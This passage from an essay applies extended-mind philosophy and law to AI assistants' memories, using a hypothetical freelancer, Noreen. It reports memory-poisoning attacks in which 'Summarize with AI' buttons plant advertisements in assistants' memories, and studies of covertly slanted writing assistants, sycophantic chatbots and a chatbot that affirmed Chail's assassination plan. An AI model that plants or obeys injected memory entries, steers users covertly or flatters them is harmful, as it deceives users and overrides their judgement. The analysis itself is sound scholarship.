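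Palermos compares reading such data with reading a brain. In 2023, researchers used brain scans and AI to work out the gist of what people were thinking. The procedure was long and needed the subject's consent. Someone who gets into a phone faces neither obstacle and could read everything, so Palermos considers phone access the greater danger.

Capriati objects that most people find it less disturbing for someone to read their phone than their mind. This may be because thoughts never fit perfectly into language, while stored data are already in words or pictures. Capriati also questions whether the law should treat manipulating someone's mind through her device the same way as manipulating it through torture.

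The point about language applies better to grief than to a rate of pay. "18 cents a word" describes what Noreen's brain stores about her rate just as well as it describes what the assistant stores. As for torture, a legal category can include wrongs of very different seriousness, as assault already does. Capriati is more convincing about inferences. An entry recording that Noreen fears failure may be the assistant's guess, in which case someone who reads it isn't reading her thoughts.

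### Whether mental integrity includes devices

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for everyone's physical and mental integrity. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has a similar article, and the European Convention on Human Rights protects psychological integrity. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* that these texts don't define mental integrity and that case law hasn't clearly settled its scope. None of these texts gives Noreen, who is in Baltimore, a claim against her provider.

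Tesink and colleagues find that most proposals for a right to mental integrity assume that the mind is in the brain. Without endorsing the extended mind thesis, they ask what it would change. Suppose someone tears the page with the museum's address out of Otto's notebook just after he says he wants to go there. If the notebook is part of his mind, that person has altered the physical basis of his memory, just as a drug acting on Inga's brain could alter the basis of hers. Anyone who thinks the drug infringes Inga's mental integrity would then have to accept that tearing out the page, if done with the same intentions, infringes Otto's.

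This reasoning has uncomfortable results. Tesink and colleagues accept that, on the extended view, when prisons take away a prisoner's phone they could infringe his mental integrity, even if he doesn't suffer. A court might find the infringement justified, as it does the loss of liberty. But a parent who takes a teenager's phone at bedtime would then need the same kind of justification.

A critic of the four-step argument about tampering could accept step 1 but reject step 2 by denying that whatever extends the mind also extends the person. Tesink and colleagues attribute this view to the philosopher Buller, who thinks the morally important boundary stays with the body and its sensations. Carter and Palermos say their argument requires only faculties to extend, not persons. But its first premise is about harm to a part of a person, so it seems to require both.

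*The Right to Mental Integrity* (Cassinadri, 2025) proposes a narrower right. An act violates it only if it bypasses the person's reasoning, lacks her informed consent and causes mental harm, which can be suffering or the loss of a mental capacity. A trivial change to an app's settings wouldn't violate it. The right also protects the biological person first and her device second, so a device that manipulates her has no protection against her. Nested boundaries give a similar result.

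### Three verdicts

Interfering with Noreen's assistant could count as harm to her, as harm to her data or property, or as harm done through her dependence on it. The table lists inferences about what each verdict would require in practice.

| | Harm to the person | Harm to data or property | Harm through dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | She must agree to the particular act, as she would to an operation | The terms she accepted when she signed up may be enough | Agreeing to use the assistant doesn't settle what the provider may later take away |
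| Remedy | Damages for the injury itself, even if she lost no money | Repair of the record and payment for financial loss | Whatever lets her carry on, such as a usable copy or time to adjust |
| Provider's duty | Leave the assistant alone unless she agrees | Keep the record secure and accurate | Warn her, and avoid leaving her stranded |

### Altering: planted memories

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant advertisements in the memories of users' assistants. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies, all of them real businesses, in fields that included health, finance and law. The companies hid these attempts behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. Someone who clicked might get her summary, along with a lasting entry in her assistant's memory that named the company as a trusted source. Microsoft did not count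 how many attempts succeeded, and it says that their effect varied between assistants and over time.

*Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* (Antipov, 2026) reports a test in which even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved false data in 49% of cases. *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory* (Pal, 2026) describes a demonstration in which false memories influenced an agent's later answers and actions. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a security company's warning that an agent could still trust a planted fact weeks later, in an unrelated task. These findings show that assistants are vulnerable, but not how many people attackers have harmed.

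Suppose Noreen clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on an invoicing company's blog, and her assistant records that the company is the best choice for freelancers. *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild* (de Wet, 2026) reports that the engineer behind a tool for making these buttons denies that the word "remember" was ever meant to coerce. That is a weak defence if the assistant's records are part of Noreen's mind, because she agreed to a summary and not to a change in her memory. If the records are only data, her click looks more like consent. CSO Online's *Companies are using 'Summarize with AI' to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) describes the technique as "currently legal".

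Even on the extended view, the company may not have given Noreen a belief. Cassinadri uses Carter's test, which says an implanted attitude isn't a person's own if it bypassed her faculties and she can't give it up or weaken it. The entry bypassed Noreen's judgement, but she can delete it if she finds it. Microsoft warns that many users wouldn't suspect anything or know where to look. If belief also requires past endorsement, the advertisement was never her belief, though it can still distort the advice she gets.

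The intruder who changed Noreen's rate is an easier case for the law, because a court wouldn't have to decide where her mind ends. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentionally damaging data without authorisation, and it defines damage to include any impairment of the data's integrity. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers acts intended to impair the reliability of data, even temporarily, so it could apply to an intruder who restored the figure an hour later.

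The American statute is weaker on compensation. If Noreen charges the museum 15 cents a word for its 6,400-word catalogue, she loses $192. She can generally sue only if the losses reach $5,000 within a year, and only for economic damage. That threshold doesn't apply if the tampering affects someone's medical care, so Noreen's father might have a claim over a changed pill time even though she has none over a changed rate. The exception fits the dependence verdict because it depends on what people use the data for.

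The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also allows compensation for non-material damage, such as distress. Someone who never noticed the edit would have felt no distress, but she might still have a claim if the edit were an assault.

### Reading: phones, logs and advertising

The assault argument is about harm to a part of a person, so it doesn't obviously cover a provider that shows Noreen's record to the police, since copying the record leaves it intact. Cassinadri also separates privacy from mental integrity. Someone who never learns of a breach may suffer no mental harm, but the intruder has still violated her right to control information about her mind. If she finds out, she may begin to censor herself. Noreen might stop telling the assistant about her father's health, which would make it less useful as a memory.

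Carter and Palermos find an encouraging precedent in *Riley v. California* (2014). Police stopped David Riley for a traffic violation, searched his phone without a warrant and found incriminating evidence. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". But he also wrote that phones hold the privacies of life, which is enough to justify the decision without any claim about where minds end. The ruling still lets police search a phone with a warrant.

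In *Mind my extended mind* (Cardiff University, 2023), Palermos suggests that mental data might deserve absolute protection, so that nobody could lawfully read them in any circumstances. Companies could also encrypt the data so well that they would stay unreadable even if the law required access. He acknowledges that such protection could do harm if, for example, police needed the data to prevent a terrorist attack. It would also let a fraudster keep his accounts in his assistant's memory, safe from any warrant, while police could still read the same figures in a paper ledger. Calling an assistant's memory part of the person therefore doesn't settle how private it should be.

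The provider's control of the record adds a difficulty that didn't arise with Riley's phone. In 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple break the security of an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the dispute ended when a third party found another way in. Carter and Palermos note that the FBI could get data from Apple's cloud much more easily, because the data was on Apple's computers. Noreen's whole record is also on her provider's computers.

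Courts can also order companies to keep or hand over such records in disputes that don't involve the user. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York, hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI, ordered the company to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. In November, she ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. If logs are only business records, this is an ordinary use of evidence, and removing those details protects the users. But if some logs are parts of people's memories, the court stopped people from forgetting things in order to help settle someone else's lawsuit. The dependence verdict barely applies here, unless fear of disclosure makes people stop using a tool they need.

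Privacy statutes mostly treat a record like Noreen's as data about her. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025, gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their personal data and to opt out of targeted advertising. If an advertiser who used Noreen's record were using part of her mind, the company would have to ask her first instead of leaving it to her to opt out.

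California has given special protection to neural data since January 2025, but only to information that comes from measuring the nervous system, not to anything inferred from other sources. The law could cover a brain scan that revealed Noreen's rate, but it wouldn't cover the same figure in her assistant.

### Withdrawing: the retirement of GPT-4o

In 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which many people relied on for long conversations. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) cites an estimate that this affected 800,000 users. Many users protested, and Bye and Kuhlmann criticize commentators for treating the protests as proof of unhealthy attachment instead of asking what the users had lost.

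They use the extended mind thesis to explain the loss, but their argument doesn't depend on it. If a system is part of how someone thinks, restricting it restricts the conditions of her thinking. They say this infringes *cognitive liberty*, the right to control one's own mental processes. They argue that even if the system is only scaffolding, disrupting a working reasoning environment "demands justification proportionate to what it severs". The company should explain what it is doing, whose thinking it affects and why, and how users can consent or object.

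Bye and Kuhlmann also argue that memory features don't preserve what these users valued, because they keep a description of the user but not the working environment. If Noreen reasoned best by arguing with one particular model, a new model with all her entries might still be a poor replacement. This is a problem for anyone who would protect her stored memory but leave the provider free to change the model.

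The protests show that GPT-4o mattered to people, but not whether it helped them reason. Bye and Kuhlmann admit that there is no settled method for distinguishing extension of the mind, useful scaffolding and harmful dependency, and they think users are often best placed to supply the evidence. Users do seem well placed to say what a conversation is for, but less so to judge whether it improves their thinking, since Shaw and Nave's participants stayed confident when the chatbot misled them.

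If retiring a model counted as an injury to each user, OpenAI might need everyone's consent, and a single user could keep an old model running for good. In a footnote, Carter and Palermos speculate that when couples or teams think together, removing one member could count as an assault on another who didn't agree to it. They mention divorce as an example. Most people will take this as a reason to doubt the argument, since a husband who leaves his wife may harm her badly but doesn't assault her. A company that stops offering a model seems more like the husband, but one that deletes Noreen's record destroys something made largely from what she told it, and the comparison with divorce doesn't excuse that.

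Rita Leggett, who had epilepsy, received a brain implant that warned her of coming seizures. She came to regard it as part of herself, but the manufacturer ran into financial trouble and forced her to have it removed. She suffered for years afterwards. Tesink and colleagues explain that, on the usual view of the mind, the removal may have infringed her mental integrity because it caused her anguish. On the extended view, it did so by taking away part of her mind, and her anguish made the infringement worse.

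Cassinadri compares Leggett with another patient in the same trial, whose device of the same kind made her feel sick and out of control. Both devices were close to the brain and constantly involved in the patient's mental life. Cassinadri concludes that such a device becomes part of someone's self only if the person also accepts it as her own. GPT-4o's users presumably differed in this way too, and OpenAI could hardly have examined 800,000 people to find out which of them had accepted the model as Leggett accepted her device.

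It could have met its duties under the dependence verdict without examining anyone. Those duties might include giving long notice, keeping both models available for a period, and giving people who relied heavily on the old model a way to keep using it for longer. It would owe users less under the data verdict, since a user whose records survive has lost no data.

The law gives users some control over their records but little over the model. The GDPR entitles people to a portable copy of data they have provided, but regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred about them. Recent laws on companion chatbots mostly address the risks of using a chatbot rather than of losing one. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require operators to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither law gives users a right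 to keep a model. China's 2026 rules prohibit companies from engineering emotional dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann report that major platforms responded by removing their companion features, which cut millions of people off from the exchanges they had built up.

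## Manipulation through an assistant's answers

An invoicing company that wants Noreen's business can pay her assistant's provider instead of planting an entry in the assistant's memory. Suppose she asks which invoicing service to use, and two are equally good, but one costs $8 a month and the other $20. The provider earns a commission on the $20 service, so the assistant recommends it without mentioning the commission. She follows the advice and spends an extra $144 a year, though nobody has broken into her account or altered her record.

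### What makes influence manipulative

Manipulating someone means steering what she thinks or does in a way that bypasses her judgement and for a purpose she hasn't agreed to. The recommendation fits this definition because the provider steers Noreen to earn its commission and hides the fact that would have made her compare prices. If the model had misread a price list, the bad advice would have been an error, because nobody would have been steering her. If the more expensive service also filed her taxes, and the assistant had truthfully told her so, it would have persuaded her with a reason she could check. If she had asked it to favour services with a Portuguese version, doing so would have been personalisation she wanted.

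A personalised assistant can keep acting on habits its user is trying to change. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024), imagine a dieter whose assistant relies on a record of past behaviour, so it keeps showing takeaway offers and even has a pizza delivered. At first this is an error, because the software doesn't yet take the diet into account. It becomes manipulation if the provider knows about the diet and continues the offers because they sell.

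Carter (2020), in *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, describes more drastic cases, in which someone violates a person's freedom of thought by bypassing her faculties, either to implant an attitude she can't easily give up or to wipe out one of her own. Most of what an assistant does doesn't meet this condition, since Noreen reads the recommendation and could change her mind next week. But Carter offers the condition as sufficient for a violation, not necessary, so milder cases may count too.

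### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the early large language model GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society in one group and that it is bad for society in the other.

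People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as people who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had a matching effect in the opposite direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. This effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the critical assistant shifted opinion by a similar amount the other way.

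Convenience explains only part of the difference in what people wrote. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards their assistant's side. The slant was already present in people's first sentences, whereas Jakesch and colleagues would have expected it to grow gradually if arguments had persuaded them. The researchers suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing, but couldn't establish the mechanism.

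Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% disagreed that the suggestions were balanced when the suggestions matched their view, compared with 30% when they didn't. The assistant may also have changed how participants remembered their earlier opinions. At the end, Jakesch and colleagues asked them what they had thought before the discussion. Their answers differed by about 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant they had used, although random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions similar.

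Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, voting by felons and standardised testing among the topics. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale and reports that people's views moved even when they didn't accept the suggested text. Most participants found the suggestions reasonable and didn't realise that their views had changed.

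Williams-Ceci and colleagues also gave some people similar material to read as ordinary text. This shifted their attitudes less, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes one way the shift might happen. The writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had suggested the ideas they chose from. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect.

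Slanted answers can influence readers too. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people saw search results on one of several debated topics, with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Their attitudes, intentions and policy views ended up closer to the summary's position than those of people who saw no summary. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. Moving a summary up the page doesn't improve its reasons, so at least that part of the effect wasn't persuasion by reasons.

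Jakesch and colleagues surveyed participants in the same session, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed theirs after the writing task. These results show that opinions can change within minutes, but not that the changes last. Someone who writes with the same assistant every day is influenced again each time, and the effects might add up or wear off.

Covert influence can also have an aim many people would approve of. In another experiment, 672 people used AI suggestions while assessing Jennifer and John, two applicants for a financial analyst job. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* reports that participants offered Jennifer significantly less pay than John when the suggestions about her were neutral or stressed her warmth. The gap largely disappeared when the suggestions called her analytical and confident. An employer who secretly used such suggestions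 on its managers would be manipulating them, even if the result was fairer pay.

### Whether warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about the slant didn't meaningfully reduce the shift in their attitudes.

Warnings about flattery have had a similar result. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), each participant discussed one personal problem with a chatbot, sending it eight messages. The chatbot had hidden instructions to respond as someone who considered the participant's actions reasonable and morally acceptable. Warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Presenting an AI as having values looks more promising. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on a writing AI presented this way. But relying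 less on an assistant may not be enough, because the views of Williams-Ceci's participants shifted even when they rejected the assistant's words.

These results count against defining manipulation as influence that would stop working if its target knew about it. Under that definition, a slanted assistant would no longer be manipulative once a warning had failed to stop its influence. A general warning is also of little use to Noreen, because she learns from it that some suggestions may be slanted, but not which ones or what a fair assistant would have written.

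People may resist manipulation better if they give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy before seeing an AI system's answer. When the system disagreed, they changed their answer in about 33% of those trials. Even so, working with a biased system made their own judgements more biased.

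### Support that serves someone else

In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett define *scaffolding* as outside structure that changes the mental demands of a task. A wall planner, for example, lets someone find two free days at a glance. Scaffolding is *hostile* when it changes those demands in ways that undermine the user's interests and serve someone else's. A planner that merely wastes time isn't hostile, because nobody gains from it.

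Their main example is the slot machine. On a fair mechanical machine, a player could roughly estimate the odds by watching the reels. If each of three reels has ten equally likely stops, one of them a bell, three bells come up once in 1,000 plays. On an electronic machine, a random number generator chooses the result and the reels only display it. If it chooses from 50 hidden stops per reel, still with one bell on each, three bells come up once in 125,000 plays, even though the player still sees ten stops per reel.

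Many of the hidden stops correspond to blanks beside the winning symbol, so the reels often seem to have just missed it. According to the 1984 patent for this method, players should perceive the machine to "present greater chances of payoff" than it has. The casino profits from the player's normally useful ability to estimate chances from how an object moves.

Casinos also adapt to individual players. In 2005, Harrah's planned a system that estimated how much each gambler could lose before giving up. Shortly before a player reached that "pain point", an employee called a Luck Ambassador would bring them vouchers. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to less obvious methods, such as sending credits straight to the machine.

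Kim Sterelny worried about sabotaged diaries, but doubts that anyone would gain much by tampering with resources that many people share. Sharing makes a subway map more reliable, and someone who writes a malicious phrasebook can't know who will use it or how to profit when they do. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino controls the whole environment and knows whom it is manipulating, and that phones now let other companies do much the same.

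Noreen's assistant is more like the casino than the phrasebook. Her provider knows who she is and what she is about to decide, and nobody else sees the answer she gets, so nobody else can point out a slant. Osler retells a similar case from Robert Clowes, in which Otto keeps a list of his favourite places in New York in an app. After an upgrade, the app shows him a general top ten instead. He keeps visiting the places on the list, believing they are his own favourites, although a company's commercial policy now determines the list.

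Whether scaffolding is hostile depends on the task. Noreen's assistant may be excellent at chasing unpaid invoices but hostile when she chooses an invoicing service, and its good work on the invoices is one reason she doesn't check its recommendation. Timms and Spurrett say they are interested in scaffolding, not in the boundaries of minds, so their account applies whether or not the assistant is part of Noreen's mind.

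### Delusions that a user and a chatbot build together

Sometimes the false idea starts with the user. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail spent weeks telling a chatbot companion called Sarai about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a Sith assassin, after the villains of the *Star Wars* films. The chatbot called his plan wise and assured him that he was well trained. On Christmas Day, he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and police arrested him. An assessment found that he had psychosis, and a court later sentenced him for treason.

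Osler argues that Chail's delusion was spread across him and the chatbot. Like a diary, the chatbot helped him record and develop his plans. It also seemed to be a companion who shared his view of reality, whereas a friend might have shown alarm. People with delusions often don't act on them, and Osler speculates that the chatbot's agreement helped lead Chail to act on his. A single case can't show this, particularly as Chail was already ill.

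Healthy users may experience a milder version of the problem, because a chatbot usually has only their account to go on. In Osler's example, a user asks Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that the user's mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude assumes the inheritance exists and suggests consulting a lawyer. If Noreen writes that a client is cheating her, her assistant may help her build a case against the client before anyone has asked whether the claim is true.

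An assistant that agrees with a user's suspicions isn't manipulating her if nobody is steering her. But if its provider discovered that agreeable answers keep people subscribed, and left them in for that reason, it would be using her suspicions to keep her as a customer. Osler doubts that companies will discourage such conversations, because the conversations build trust, which makes people use the product more.

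### A foreign part accepted as one's own

The computer security expert Paul Syverson has described an attack that he likens to gaslighting, where an adversary gets a system to treat a foreign component as part of itself. *Hacking the extended mind* (Zebrowski, 2019) applies this to people. If devices can be parts of minds, an adversary might get a person to accept a foreign component as part of her own mind.

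Suppose Noreen's provider adds a component that writes paid recommendations as if they were entries in her stored memory. When she asks about invoicing, she reads "You prefer the $20 service." She assumes she once said so and signs up.

Whether this is gaslighting in Syverson's sense depends on what it takes to be part of a mind. If constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement are enough, the component becomes part of Noreen's mind once she relies on it. The adversary's false claim then becomes true, and nothing foreign is left to detect. Also requiring past endorsement avoids this result, because Noreen never endorsed the preference. Defenders of the extended mind thesis therefore have another reason to keep that requirement.

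Zebrowski thinks the security problem remains no matter how philosophers revise their account of the mind. That seems right in practice, because an engineer can find out who installed the component, who can change it and who pays for its recommendations without deciding whether it is part of the user.

### Whether extension makes manipulation worse

A supporter of the extended mind thesis can argue that manipulation does more harm when the assistant is part of the user. People rarely check their own memories the way they check what a salesman tells them. By Clark's test, a source is part of someone's mind only while she isn't on guard against it, so any outside part of her mind is open to manipulation. The influence may also seem like her own thinking, which makes her less likely to question it and more likely to defend it.

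But people also lower their guard with others they trust. A doctor who secretly takes money to prescribe a drug wrongs her patients more than a stranger who advertises it does. We can explain this by her deception and their misplaced trust, without supposing that she is part of their minds.

Influence can feel like someone's own thinking even when its source isn't part of her mind. Jakesch's participants had used their assistant for only a few minutes, so it couldn't have met the condition of constant use. It still shifted their opinions, and most of them didn't think it had affected their argument.

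Treating the assistant as part of the user's mind can even make its deception seem less wrong. Deception normally involves one agent misleading another, and it is hard to see how a part of Noreen could deceive her in that way. If the assistant is part of her, its flattery looks more like her own vanity than like a lie. The formal measures of boundary violations have a related problem, because they don't detect a lie that starts inside the boundary.

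Treating an assistant as part of its user's mind may also shift responsibility to the user. Clowes and colleagues describe Janet, a recruitment consultant whose AI system turns out to discriminate between candidates. If the system is only a tool, most of the blame seems to fall on its developer. If it is part of Janet's mind, she seems responsible for the decisions, as people usually are for what they decide. By the same reasoning, choosing the overpriced invoicing service would be Noreen's own bad judgement, which is a strange conclusion given that her assistant's provider took a commission.

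A supporter could reply that the provider is still a separate agent acting on part of Noreen from outside, like someone who slips a drug into her coffee. Nobody would blame her for what the drug made her do. This reply avoids the strange result, but the deception and abuse of trust already explain why the provider acted wrongly.

Telakivi and colleagues cite Clowes and colleagues for the view that the biggest questions about manipulation are the same whether an AI extender is part of the mind or only affects it causally. Buller similarly argues in *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis* that we may be wrong to fear that extended minds are more open to invasion.

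### Advertising, flattery and political slant

If the assistant labelled its recommendation as paid, Noreen would probably compare prices. By Clark's test, the recommendation would then not count as part of her mind, because she would be wary of it. A law requiring such labels would protect users by making their minds slightly smaller, which suggests that it isn't always worth keeping something as part of a person's mind. A label on a particular answer may also work better than the general warnings in the experiments, because she would know which answer to doubt and why.

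Flattery, by contrast, seems to work because the assistant appears to be separate from its user. When it tells Noreen that a quarrel was entirely her client's fault, she takes comfort because someone else seems to agree with her. If she regarded the answer as her own opinion repeated, it would give her no further reason to believe it. So the less the assistant seems like part of her, the more harm its flattery can do. Spurrett's *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies* studies products that harm or manipulate people through their feelings, starting with the cigarette. An assistant that a provider had tuned to flatter lonely users into talking longer would be another such product.

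An assistant can have a political slant that nobody intended. Jakesch and colleagues use the term *latent persuasion* for the influence of a model that produces some opinions more often than others, and they point out that its opinions may be accidental. A slant that nobody knows about is an error with political effects, but it becomes manipulation if the provider chooses it, or finds it and keeps quiet because it suits the company. The same slant may also reach millions of people, far more than a dishonest adviser misleads.

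If the model is part of Noreen's mind, its slant is one of her own biases, like one she picked up from her parents. That makes it awkward for the provider to remove. Clowes and colleagues consider an app that gives its users facts about women's basketball. When the maker fixes a bug, it changes some of their extended beliefs without asking them, but they would hardly object, because they wanted accurate facts. With the death penalty, people disagree about which view is correct. If the model is part of its users' minds, a provider that made it more neutral would be changing their minds on a moral question without their consent.

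If the model is outside Noreen's mind, the provider is more like a newspaper that changes its editorial line. The provider can correct the slant at once, as long as it tells its users, and Noreen can ask another company's assistant the same question.
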